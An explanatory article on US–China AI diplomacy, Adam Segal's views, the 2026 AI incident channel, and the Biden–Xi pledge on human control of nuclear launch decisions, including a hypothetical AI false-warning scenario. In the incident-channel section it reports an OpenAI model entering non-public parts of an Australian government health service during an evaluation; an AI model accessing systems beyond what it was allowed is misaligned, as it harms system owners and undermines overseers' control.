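# Adam Segal on US–China AI dialogue, AI in nuclear command and military AI risk

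## Adam Segal's work and his view of the AI contest with China

Adam Segal is an American specialist in Chinese technology policy and cyber conflict. He directs the Digital and Cyberspace Policy program at the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a New York think tank, where he also holds a chair in emerging technologies and national security. He began his career as an analyst of nuclear weapons and missile defense, and he was working in the State Department when American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss artificial intelligence. He has therefore worked on both weapons and technology policy, which bear on whether the United States and China can agree on ways to make military AI less dangerous.

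Much of the vocabulary for that problem comes from the Cold War. The Geneva meeting was an official, or Track I, dialogue between government representatives. Scholars, former officials and other experts hold unofficial talks, known as Track II. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping endorsed human control of nuclear weapons, the principle that a person and not an AI system decides whether to use them. This took "a year of grinding diplomacy", according to *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026), a commentary from CNAS, a Washington defense think tank. The principle covers one decision within nuclear command and control, the people, procedures, sensors and communications a state uses to detect attack and to decide on, order or withhold nuclear use. Arms control is more demanding because it requires agreed limits on the weapons states hold or how they use them, usually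 with verification, the means by which one party checks that another is keeping the agreement. A confidence-building measure, such as a hotline, a notification or an exchange of doctrine, lowers the risk of misjudgement without limiting weapons.

### Career

Segal's first post in the field was with the China Project of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, where he wrote about missile defense, nuclear weapons and Asian security. At the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), he turned to technology. His books include *Digital Dragon* (2003), on Chinese high-technology firms, and *The Hacked World Order* (2016), on the geopolitics of cyberspace. He also continued to work on military questions. His official CFR biography, *Adam Segal*, lists a task force report on Chinese military power among those he directed. It also lists visiting posts at Tsinghua University and the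 Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences.

Segal joined the State Department in April 2023 as a senior adviser on cyberspace and digital policy, and led the drafting of the government's international strategy for cyberspace before leaving in June 2024. He was still an official when the Geneva talks took place, so his independent judgement of them is mainly in what he has published since leaving. It is unclear whether he had any role in the talks. His biographies from CFR and the American Academy in Berlin, which hosted him in spring 2026, both list the cyberspace strategy as his work at the department and include nothing about AI diplomacy.

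### A contest with two leaders and no finish line

In February 2025 Segal discussed the AI contest at length with James Lindsay, the host of a Council on Foreign Relations podcast, in the episode *DeepSeek Upends AI Competition, With Adam Segal*. A month earlier DeepSeek, a Chinese company that grew out of a hedge fund, had released a model that reasoned about as well as its American rivals and reportedly cost $6 million to train. Nvidia, the American company that designs the chips such models were thought to need in huge numbers, briefly lost about $600 billion in market value. Segal thought the reaction was overdone, and he called the popular comparison with Sputnik, the Soviet satellite that alarmed Americans in 1957, "a bit of an exaggeration". The $6 million covered only the last stage of training, he said, and later analyses put DeepSeek's full investment at more than $1.3 billion and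 its stock of Nvidia processors at around fifty thousand.

Segal described AI as "a bipolar world" for now, after considering the other possible competitors. France has a competitive company in Mistral, but the European Union has tried to compete through regulation, on the theory that firms required to meet European rules at home will also follow them abroad. Russia has good mathematicians but no access to the most powerful chips, because sanctions have left it dependent on China. If Segal is right, an agreement between Washington and Beijing would bind the two states that matter most, though he did not draw that conclusion himself.

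Segal used the word "race" reluctantly. He said people who talk of Sputnik or a moonshot imagine an end point, where the contest is over once one side lands first. AI has no agreed destination. It might lead to artificial general intelligence, a system with human-level ability across most kinds of problem, or to a set of narrower tools for tasks such as predicting how proteins fold. Segal remarked drily that the boosters who expect general intelligence within two to five years had been saying so for a decade. He also doubted that whoever gets there first can lock in the advantage by controlling the chips and growing too large for anyone to catch, a belief that gives the race its urgency. He thought DeepSeek was a reminder that this probably would not happen.

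The doubt rests on diffusion, the spread of a technology from its first developer to other states, firms and users. OpenAI suspected DeepSeek of distillation, which means training a model on the answers given by someone else's model, and Segal described the practice as common in the field. Technology also spreads because companies publish open-source models, and because Chinese and American researchers have long studied and written papers together. Segal also cited the view of his CFR colleague Michael Horowitz, who has written on how technology spreads and changes military power, that a first mover's lead would be short-lived. Segal gave no sign of disagreeing.

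Later events have supported the argument. In July 2026 the Chinese firm Moonshot released a model called Kimi K3, and within two weeks it posted the model's weights, the trained parameters that let anyone with enough hardware run it. Chris McGuire, another fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), judged in CFR's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* that K3 was the best open-weight model and probably the most capable Chinese one. Six months earlier, he had put the American lead over Chinese competitors at seven months. Segal had also expected an American lead, telling Lindsay that the United States would stay at the cutting edge for perhaps five to ten years. A lead of only months could last that long if American labs keep advancing and Chinese labs keep matching their earlier results.

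### Chip controls and the case against maximum speed

DeepSeek's success at first seemed to show that American export controls had failed. The Biden administration restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022, revised the rules a year later, and issued further measures as it left office, partly to stop Chinese companies from using the cloud to rent chips they could not buy. Lindsay said the failure could mean either that Washington had not enforced the controls or that it had forced China to learn to do without American chips.

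Segal answered that it was early to judge but that the controls were having an effect. DeepSeek's chief executive had named chips as the company's biggest constraint. Segal then drew on Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, who argues that observers pay too much attention to breakthroughs in AI and too little to how companies across an economy adopt it. Electricity, the usual comparison, changed war through the ordinary things it powered rather than through a special electric weapon. Wide use of AI also requires chips, so a shortage can slow China down even after one of its labs has matched an American model.

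Segal thus argues that models will spread to China whatever Washington does, but that scarce chips limit their use there. He also granted that the second of Lindsay's readings had "a grain of truth". Chinese professors used to look down on work with private companies, but under pressure from the controls, universities and state laboratories have started to cooperate with them. Segal expected this to make China more innovative in the long run. This is an awkward concession for a supporter of the controls, since it means they gain time now but make China a stronger competitor later. Segal did not say how he would weigh these two effects.

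Lindsay asked whether the government should tell Silicon Valley to move as fast as possible. Segal said no: "I don't think we want to race to the bottom". He wanted heavy investment and agreed that export controls alone would never be enough, but he objected to dropping safeguards in order to win. He argued that some regulation could help companies, because a single federal law would spare them fifty different state ones. He also argued that, because nobody yet knows the risks, practices such as red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave, ought to become national standards instead of voluntary promises. The United States could adopt these safeguards regardless of what China does, and Segal did not present them as something to negotiate.

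### The 2024 proposals and what they leave out

Segal had made the domestic case in more detail three months before the podcast, in *Artificial Intelligence Priorities for the Next Administration*, written with Sebastian Elbaum, CFR's technologist-in-residence, and published on 26 November 2024. They urged the incoming Trump administration to set up an AI Commission. They argued that the market often rewards companies for releasing a product before they can vouch for its safety, and that no existing agency has the expertise, resources and authority to write rules, inspect systems and fine those responsible when a system fails. They modelled the commission on the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which oversees vehicle safety. The commission would collect and investigate incidents and, where necessary, order a recall.

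They also wanted public money for AI research in universities. The National Science Foundation spent a little over $800 million on AI research in 2023, enough to train only a couple of large models, and Elbaum and Segal worried that academics would lose the means to judge the companies' products independently. The timing was poor, at least for the commission. They acknowledged that Donald Trump had promised to revoke Biden's executive order on AI and to shrink the government, and he had revoked the order by the time of the podcast.

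They listed three efforts at international coordination. One was the Hiroshima process of the Group of Seven (G7) industrial democracies, which took the American companies' voluntary safety commitments abroad. The others were the Bletchley Declaration, from Britain's AI safety summit, and the Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, which the United States had signed that September. They mentioned neither the Geneva talks nor the Biden–Xi statement, issued ten days earlier.

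This omission is limited evidence of Segal's views. The passage answers a question about regulatory norms, and a declaration by two leaders about nuclear weapons is hardly a regulatory norm. Elbaum and Segal may also have finished writing before the declaration appeared. But they did not confine themselves to civilian AI, since they described Biden's national security memorandum on AI from the previous month, so a sentence on the nuclear declaration would have fit. They did not include talks with China in their list of AI priorities for a new president. Segal may have thought such talks futile, premature or outside the scope of a short article, but the text doesn't show which.

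### Where his view has moved

By May 2025 Segal was putting more weight on instability. At a Council on Foreign Relations panel, transcribed in the Council's *National Security in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he said that uncertainty about AI was itself a danger. He argued that no one has a good sense of who is winning, or whether anyone will, and that a government that believes it has only a brief opportunity may do something rash to stop a rival. Confidence-building measures in arms control exist to prevent this kind of misjudgement, but Segal did not propose a remedy. He praised the US AI Safety Institute, a government body that tested advanced models, partly because it gave foreign partners one place to go to discuss safety standards. He also raised the spread of AI to weaker actors. Early fears about terrorists and basement hackers in cyberspace had proved overstated,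 he said, but they might come true with AI applied to biological weapons or hacking.

In his contribution to McGuire, Duffy and colleagues' *How 2026 Could Decide the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, published in January 2026, Segal told American policymakers to watch four things in China: innovation and diffusion, adoption for national security, the position of private firms, and uptake of Chinese systems abroad. He wrote that the People's Liberation Army wants AI to speed up communication and decision making. He also warned that outsiders can see little, because diffusion is hard to measure and chip makers have reasons to overstate or understate what they have achieved, and he closed by asking for "some humility". He was writing about analysis, but anyone who had to verify an agreement would face the same difficulties.

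The larger shift came later that year in Segal's essay *The AI Balance of Power*, and it concerned the most advanced forms AI might take. He still called the AI world bipolar, now with figures to support the claim. In 2024 the United States produced forty notable models, China fifteen and Europe three, and as of May 2025 the United States had about 75 percent of the world's AI cluster performance, against China's 15 percent. But he also reported that many leaders of the top labs expect superintelligence, AI that surpasses humans in every field, within three to five years. He did not endorse the forecast, but he argued that American strategy has to prepare for that possibility. If AI systems learn to improve themselves rapidly, and if development stays as expensive as it is, the middle powers "will never be able to catch up".

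That partly conflicts with his view on the podcast that a permanent lead was unlikely. But the essay describes a gap between the two AI powers and everyone else, and Segal did not predict that the United States would take a permanent lead over China.

He had also come to see the labs as geopolitical actors in their own right that understand the technology better than the governments supposed to regulate them. In 2024 he wanted a regulator with powers of inspection and recall. The 2026 essay puts more emphasis on a productive and predictable relationship between the labs and the state. He warned that if the government politicised that relationship or overstepped, it would slow innovation and make other countries trust American technology less. He had in mind the Pentagon's decision to designate the AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk after a dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons.

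Segal doesn't discuss the Geneva talks or the Biden–Xi statement in the podcast, the panel, the January article or the essay. He also wasn't among the five CFR experts listed as speakers for *Unpacking the Trump-Xi Summit* (2026), a Council on Foreign Relations press briefing held on 25 September. The nearest he has come to judging a bilateral agreement is a comment on survey results. He and Jessica Brandt, a CFR colleague, surveyed foreign policy experts on where AI would stand in 2035. More respondents chose a US–China agreement than any other route to binding international rules on AI. In *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, Brandt and Segal called such an agreement "a dim prospect, given the state of U.S.-China relations", and added that it would leave out most of the world.

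Brandt and Segal's *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* gives the full survey results. The experts split on how widely frontier AI would spread, with 54 percent expecting dozens of states and other actors to be able to build it by 2035 and 46 percent expecting only two or three. They also thought that putting AI into military systems makes war between great powers more likely, through loss of control, faster cyberattacks and rushed decisions. And 43 percent expected a binding treaty to concentrate AI in fewer hands. This puzzled Brandt and Segal, who guessed that respondents may have been picturing a Cold War arms control agreement, meant to keep the number of players small. The 362 respondents came from CFR's members and a network of partner institutes, and 84 percent were in North America, so the results reflect the views of a well-informed and mostly American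 group. They answered between 30 April and 16 June 2026, three months before Trump and Xi met in Washington.

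## The Geneva talks of May 2024 and the official dialogue since

The official dialogue on AI goes back to November 2023, when Biden and Xi met at Woodside, near San Francisco, and agreed that their governments should discuss the technology's risks. They left the agenda open. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that Biden, at a press conference mostly about fentanyl, Taiwan and Gaza, spoke only of working out what was useful, dangerous and acceptable. Nuclear command and control looked like a natural subject, because Chinese officials had shown signs that they might agree to keep AI out of it.

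Unofficial talks had prepared officials to take up AI. A participant in a Track II meeting in Thailand told DefenseScoop that without such meetings, AI would probably not have been among the summit's seven results. The participant said the subject was so complicated that officials on both sides had to grow comfortable with it before they would recommend it to their leaders. The participant was assessing their own work, but the account explains how a new and technical subject reached two presidents.

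### Geneva, 14 May 2024

The delegations talked for seven hours in a Geneva hotel, with about nine officials on each side, according to The Japan Times (2024). Yang Tao, who ran the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese delegation. Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology, and Tarun Chhabra of the White House National Security Council led the American one. The Chinese account of the meeting, which the newsletter Geopolitechs published in English, lists participants from China's science and industry ministries, its economic planning commission, its internet regulator and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office. The American agencies included the Commerce Department, which writes the export controls on chips.

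Each government published its own summary the next day. An American spokesperson said the envoys had raised "the misuse of AI" by China and others in "candid and constructive" discussions, according to Keaten and Chan's Associated Press report, *In first AI dialogue, US cites 'misuse' of AI by China*. China's summary gave more space to global governance, which China wanted the United Nations to lead, and recorded a "stern stance" on American restrictions and pressure. According to that summary, both sides also accepted that AI carries risks as well as opportunities, and reaffirmed what their leaders had agreed at Woodside.

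The two sides issued no joint statement and announced no decisions. China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024) described this as the expected result. A week after the meeting, Manoj Harjani, a researcher at RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, wrote in *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024) that both governments had set the bar low and that the meeting mattered mainly as a precedent. He also warned that a second Trump administration might suspend the talks.

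### Why the talks went nowhere

The American delegation had hoped for more. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times, for *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), that the Chinese officials dismissed worries about runaway AI as academic and soon turned to export controls. Chris McGuire, who led US–China AI policy at the National Security Council under Biden, similarly writes in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that Washington sent technical experts to describe the gravest shared risks, while Beijing sent diplomats to complain about chips.

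China's science and industry ministries also attended, and the two American leaders held policy posts, so the contrast between the delegations is a little overstated. They differed more in who ran them and for what purpose. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the technical ministries only supported the foreign ministry, and Beijing treated the talks as another way to steady the relationship, much as it had once treated climate talks. Washington wanted a specialised channel for managing risk. Accounts also differ on the main subject. Brookings, a Washington think tank, describes a meeting about military applications, whereas McGuire and the Los Angeles Times's sources recall a broader discussion of danger. The talks lasted seven hours and could have covered both. All the named witnesses are American, and there is little on the Chinese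 view beyond the official summary.

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, gave the Los Angeles Times two reasons for the Chinese response. He said that Beijing sees any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap", and that in 2024 it did not share the American belief that a far more general and less controllable AI was close. Chinese policy focused on using AI across the economy, so losing control of an advanced system seemed a remote risk. Sullivan thought Xi and his foreign minister had been sincere in authorising talks but felt much less urgency than the Americans did.

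Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in Geneva, was more suspicious. He told the same newspaper that Chinese technologists follow American work closely and fully understand what is at stake. He thinks they trail because they lack computing power, not because they chose a different path. The newspaper also described a familiar pattern in which Beijing pleads that it is behind and wins concessions as a result. Better evidence of danger should make the Chinese side more serious if Sullivan is right, but if Remler is right, it might only lead Beijing to demand more in return. Either way, Beijing had reason to bring up chips, which its AI companies badly lacked.

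### Revival in 2026

The two presidents issued their statement on nuclear weapons six months after Geneva, but officials held no second round. Sullivan says he urged the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue but found little interest. Harjani's warning had come true, and the gap lasted until 2026. In September 2026, Xiao Qian, a security scholar at Tsinghua University, wrote in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that it was remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without official talks.

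Washington changed its mind about AI dialogue with China because of an American model, Anthropic's Mythos. In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that the model was exceptionally good at breaking into computer systems, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent became alarmed after the country's largest banks told him how exposed they were. Before Trump's visit to Beijing on 13–15 May, a senior official told reporters that the White House wanted a channel of communication on AI but had not decided what form it should take.

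China's foreign ministry was the first to announce that the presidents had agreed to set up an intergovernmental dialogue, and Bessent ranked the coming talks on "AI protocols" among the summit's three most important achievements, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. When CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* appeared, the US government had not yet issued a matching statement, and its trade representative had said that chip export controls did not come up.

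Brandt and Segal's survey of experts began before this summit and ended after it, and they still thought a binding US–China agreement was unlikely when they wrote up the results. The talks that followed do not prove them wrong, because binding rules require far more of both governments than a dialogue does.

The first session took place in September. Reuters reported beforehand that Bessent would lead it (Chen 2026, *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*), and Xinhua described the exchange as part of a round of economic and trade consultations (*Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026). The National Security Council and the State Department had been in charge at Geneva. The new arrangement gives the talks a powerful patron in Bessent, but it also puts AI safety next to tariffs and market access, which makes it harder to keep the subject separate from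 bargaining over chips.

Trump and Xi then met in Washington on 24 and 25 September. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", which Beijing calls the China–US AI Dialogue, and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The dialogue was due to meet again by November. SCSP (2026) pointed out in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* that neither government agreed to slow anything down. Trump had written beforehand that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". Prescott (2026) wrote in *Trump Had the Chance to Address U.S.-China AI Safety* that the summit might be remembered as a fatal blunder in which the leaders chose ceremony over action.

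In November Bessent told the National Committee on US–China Relations that the "important work" had begun, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. He expected American officials to raise checks on advanced systems before release and human authority over consequential decisions. China's public summary listed neither. The presidents discussed AI again that month in Shenzhen. Trump said there that they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). It is unclear whether officials also held the separate exchange due in November.

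### The incident channel

The dialogue's most concrete result is the channel for incidents, a confidence-building measure that could stop one government from mistaking an accident for an attack.

So far the channel is mostly an intention. No public document specifies who would staff it, what counts as a reportable incident or what either side should do after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). A case from June shows why the reporting threshold matters. During an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for health statistics. OpenAI found no sign that the model had reached patients' records. An American official could reasonably consider this too minor to report to Beijing, or could consider it the kind of event the channel is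 for, because the model had entered a foreign government's system. Officials need to settle such questions before a crisis.

Hotlines also need someone to answer. When a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in 2023, the American defense secretary tried to reach his counterpart on a crisis phone line, and the Chinese military did not connect the call. Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat who studies AI policy, fears that an AI hotline could fail in the same way once an incident becomes politically sensitive. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that in September the two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. That might help, but better equipment would not have prevented the 2023 failure, because nobody on the Chinese side chose to pick up.

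### What talks can achieve

Starting from the Geneva talks, McGuire argues that Beijing uses safety dialogues to get closer to American technology, and that it will accept real limits only when it no longer expects to catch up. He sees three options for Washington: loosen its export controls and trust China to behave, wait for an AI disaster that frightens both sides as the Cuban Missile Crisis did, or tighten the controls and widen its lead. He favours the third, along with a dialogue confined to safety in which chips are not negotiable. In May 2026 he put the American lead at eight months and thought that closing loopholes in the controls could extend it to between eighteen and twenty-four. China would then have more reason to fear American systems and to want limits on them.

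The plan's weakest part is its prediction about how China behaves when it is behind. Kimmel points out that in nuclear weapons China appears to be racing for parity instead of negotiating from a weaker position, and he considers this the better parallel for AI. If he is right, a wider gap would make China race harder. McGuire could reply that the gap has never been wide enough to seem hopeless. Remler reported in May that some Chinese lab leaders feared they would never catch up, but Moonshot released Kimi K3 only two months later. Segal expects the controls to make China more innovative in the long run, which also counts against the plan.

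Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment also wants narrow talks and rejects trading chips for safety promises, but he thinks Chinese attitudes have already changed. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, cites Shanghai AI Lab, which built its own tests for extreme risks and got results that an Anthropic co-founder called similar to his company's. The lab's work gives some support to Sullivan's explanation of Geneva over Remler's, although one laboratory's research is weak evidence of a government's negotiating position. Singer would begin the talks with methods for testing models, including how to organise red teams.

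There is also a case for signing nothing, based on how earlier agreements turned out. In 2015 China and the United States each pledged not to steal trade secrets by hacking for commercial advantage. The pledge depended on a government's intent, which neither side trusted the other to judge, and Kimmel calls it short-lived and unenforceable. Washington also came to regret the terms on which China joined the World Trade Organization. Kimmel accepts much of this argument but says it applies to only part of the agenda. Neither government wants terrorists to build a biological weapon with an AI model, and officials can share warnings about that without signing a treaty. The September arrangements are consistent with Kimmel's reply, since they committed neither side to restraint.

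Several former officials defend talks on more modest grounds. They told the South China Morning Post that dialogue gives Washington insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities, as Chow (2026) reported in July in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*. The argument is attractive because it does not depend on Chinese good faith. Even at Geneva, the Americans learned how much chips mattered to Beijing. But information flows both ways, so Singer would bar officials from explaining how they extract sensitive data from models or sharing specialised knowledge in fields such as biology. The government would need the labs' help before the talks to know what officials should withhold.

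This again raises the question of who should attend. Kimmel would ask companies, scientists and safety groups for public comments before officials set the agenda. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* puts more weight on agencies that can evaluate models, define thresholds and authorise the next step. It argues that without them, an endorsement by two leaders creates "a channel rather than a process". The incident channel fits that description for now, since it has no published threshold or staff.

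Kimmel also asked thirteen people with experience of such talks to rate twelve possible topics for value and for the chance of progress. Seven were former American officials, and six had taken part in Track II talks on AI safety. The group was very small, and Kimmel drew it largely from personal contacts. Both the officials and the Track II participants thought cooperation valuable, but the Track II participants were more hopeful about nearly every topic. The former officials gave only two topics better than even odds of progress: using new models to find and fix flaws in open-source software, and nuclear risk, the one subject on which the two governments had already reached an agreement.

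## The Biden–Xi statement on human control of nuclear weapons

Biden and Xi reached that agreement on 16 November 2024 in Lima, where they met alongside an Asia-Pacific summit two months before Biden left office. They signed nothing, but each government published its own account of the meeting, and the commitment is a single sentence in both.

### The wording

The two leaders affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to ...", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs used the same words in the English text of *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), except that it said the presidents "stressed" the need.

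The surrounding sentences differ more. In the American version, the presidents also agreed to address the risks of AI systems and to develop military AI prudently and responsibly. The Chinese readout omits both points and refers instead to cooperation and AI for good. Less than four hours later, a Chinese spokesperson published a second account, *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), with a fuller passage on AI that includes both points and changes "stressed" to "affirmed". So Beijing accepted the language on risk but left it out of its main record of the meeting.

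The statement's sentence on nuclear weapons does not mention AI. The surrounding paragraph connects it to AI, as did Jake Sullivan, who told reporters that day that it concerned the intersection of AI and nuclear doctrine, according to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting* (2024). Read alone, the sentence would rule out any automatic launch system, including one that runs on ordinary software. Neither government defined human control or said where a decision begins.

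### How Washington got there

The American policy is older and broader. The Biden administration's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, which sets out US nuclear policy, promised to keep a "human in the loop" for any action "critical to informing and executing decisions by the president" on nuclear use. Michael Klare and Xiaodon Liang quote this promise in the Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human “In the Loop”* (2024) and explain that, in practice, the phrase has meant that people check what the warning and communications systems report, deal with technical faults and make the launch decision.

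Britain and France made a similar promise with the United States the same year in a United Nations working paper. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, quotes its commitment to "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. Shanahan, a retired US Air Force lieutenant general, notes that the working paper doesn't mention AI either. He also found that the State Department had put the same language into a draft of its declaration on responsible military AI, but left any mention of nuclear weapons out of the final version.

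Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, write that the Lima sentence echoes the three-power paper. It does so only partly, because it omits the words "informing and executing". Beijing may have refused a longer text, but that is a guess.

Washington had wanted a statement like this from China for at least a year. Before the Woodside summit of November 2023, the China specialist Bonnie Glaser said the White House was interested in engaging Beijing on AI's role in nuclear command, and hopes for a joint statement were high, according to Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI risk and safety talks with China* (2023). The summit produced no nuclear pledge. Paul Dean, a State Department arms control official, later said the United States would welcome the same commitment from China and Russia that it had already made with Britain and France, as Fox News reported in *State Department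 wants China, Russia to declare AI won't control nuclear weapons*. In the autumn of 2024 China still seemed unwilling. A reporter at Sullivan's Lima briefing reminded him that Beijing had recently declined to sign a text from a summit in Seoul that ruled out AI in nuclear launches. Sullivan would not explain the change, saying only that the two sides had not had this agreement at Woodside and now did.

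Sullivan (2026) later gave more detail in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, where he says the negotiation took more than a year. He cites Chinese distrust of American proposals and also Russia's position. Russia had opposed similar language in multilateral bodies, so agreeing with Washington would put Beijing visibly at odds with Moscow. Unofficial talks may have helped. Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* credits five years of discussion in a Track II dialogue that Brookings ran with Tsinghua University, though Brookings is not a neutral judge of its own project.

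### Where AI enters a nuclear decision

A leader's order comes near the end of a longer process. Satellites, radars and other sensors detect a possible attack, and warning systems turn the signals into an alert. Officers and analysts then assess whether the alert is real, who is responsible and what the target is, and planners give the leader options for a response. The leader decides, and communications systems carry the order to the weapons crews.

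The Lima sentence covers the leader's decision. A state could use AI to filter sensor data, classify a launch, estimate its target and rank the possible replies, and still keep its word. It is less clear how the pledge applies to transmitting orders. Software can route a genuine order while leaving the decision with a person, but the pledge would be meaningless if it allowed software that could issue an order by itself. The 2022 promises covered more, since "informing" includes what happens before the decision and "executing" what happens after. Even they do not rule out AI working alongside the person in control at each critical point. Eleven months after Lima, SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI–nuclear nexus* (2025) still treated how the general agreement on human oversight should apply to the different nuclear functions as an open question.

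Experts disagree about how much AI is already in these systems. Klare and Liang wrote in November 2024 that China, Russia and the United States were installing AI for data analysis and decision support in both their conventional and nuclear command networks. Ten months later, Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into nuclear command systems or formal decision procedures. They may disagree partly about what counts as nuclear command. The US Air Force alone owns more than a hundred systems for it, and many conventional sensors and intelligence networks feed into them. Shanahan considers it "all but certain" that AI will enter those neighbouring systems.

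General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, which runs the country's nuclear forces, told senators in March 2025 that the command would use AI to "enable and accelerate decision-making" while keeping it subordinate to human authority. Both the planned use of AI and the limit on it are compatible with the Lima statement. Yuan (2026), in a survey of Chinese debates on military AI and nuclear weapons, describes similar hopes in China that generative AI will supply information for decisions and improve commanders' understanding of a changing battlefield.

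Shanahan worries about language models even when they are used far from nuclear weapons systems. An analyst might use one for a routine assessment that has nothing to do with nuclear weapons. Other staff might then draw on that assessment, without saying where it came from, in work that eventually reaches nuclear planners. The leader who receives the resulting advice would not know that AI had shaped it. Shanahan would therefore require officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options.

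### A false warning, and a person who believes it

A hypothetical crisis shows how little the pledge may help. Two nuclear-armed states, A and B, have begun to fight with conventional weapons. State A's early-warning software was trained mostly on simulations, because there is almost no real data on nuclear war. Klare and Liang warn specifically about this kind of system, which may learn patterns that exist only in the simulations and then mistake a conventional strike for the prelude to a nuclear one.

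B fires a salvo of conventional missiles at an airfield. A's software classifies the salvo as the start of a nuclear attack, with high confidence. A second program, which summarises intelligence for the duty officers, uses that alert as an input, so its summary appears to confirm the attack. The officers have four minutes to assess the warning. The software has been right in every exercise they can remember, and people under stress tend to trust machines too much (automation bias), so they pass the warning on. Planning software ranks immediate retaliation first because A's own missiles may be destroyed within 15 minutes. A's president, who has six minutes to decide, reads the recommendation and orders a launch.

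State A started a nuclear war over an attack on an airfield, yet it fully complied with the pledge because a human being controlled the decision to use nuclear weapons.

The times in the example are invented, but the time pressure is realistic. Shanahan notes that a state which launches on warning, before the incoming missiles land, may have only minutes to decide. American and Chinese security experts gave a similar warning in September 2026, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). In their scenario, an AI system interferes with a nuclear command network, and a government has minutes to judge whether its rival attacked.

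Something close to this happened without AI. In September 1983 Soviet sensors mistook sunlight reflecting off clouds for five American missiles about twenty minutes from detonation. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, reasoned that a real American attack would be far larger, and he did not recommend retaliation. Two months later NATO rehearsed a nuclear attack in an exercise called Able Archer, and Soviet forces readied real warheads in response. An American general, Leonard Perroots, guessed that the exercise had alarmed them and advised against a matching response.

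Brookings uses both stories to argue that people should keep the decision to launch, but the stories seem to support a broader conclusion, because neither man had authority to start a nuclear war. Petrov was judging a warning and Perroots was giving advice. If software had replaced both of them, the Soviet and American leaders would still have had "human control over the decision". The first of five principles for policymakers in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) is that humans remain the most essential element of nuclear command and control. That principle would cover Petrov's role as well as his leader's, while the Lima sentence covers only the leader's.

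This doesn't mean states should keep AI out of early warning altogether. A better system might have recognised the reflections in 1983 and spared Petrov the choice. Shanahan accepts that AI could make warning more reliable, but expects the dangers to outweigh the benefits if it greatly shortens the time for decisions or reduces human involvement in them. As a compromise, Klare and Liang suggest that states keep early warning separate from the systems that authorise a launch and require a person to pass information from one to the other. In the example above, that person would have helped only if they had enough time and independent information to doubt the software.

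### What the statement is worth

Sullivan told reporters in Lima that he saw no imminent risk of anyone handing nuclear weapons to AI. He was concerned about the longer-term risk that two nuclear powers with advanced AI could agree on basically nothing in either field, and he wanted a simple principle to start from. He has since responded to the objection that this principle was too easy by saying that with the Chinese government "there is no such thing as low-hanging fruit". Sandia National Laboratories, in *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025), rated the statement the most significant result of otherwise modest talks.

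Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander, writing for Brookings in July 2026, argue that the negotiators achieved less than that, because neither country's restraint depended on the other's. In their view, each country thought the policy sensible for its own reasons, and the two negotiated only the timing and context of the announcement. This is easy to accept for the United States, which had adopted a broader policy two years earlier. MacCarthy and Schonander offer no evidence for China, but the claim is plausible, since few leaders would want a machine that could start a nuclear war without them.

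Sullivan could agree with nearly all of this. A government can follow a policy and still be very reluctant to announce it alongside a rival, especially if doing so annoys a partner such as Russia. On that reading, a year of diplomacy produced a public statement but didn't change anyone's plans for nuclear weapons.

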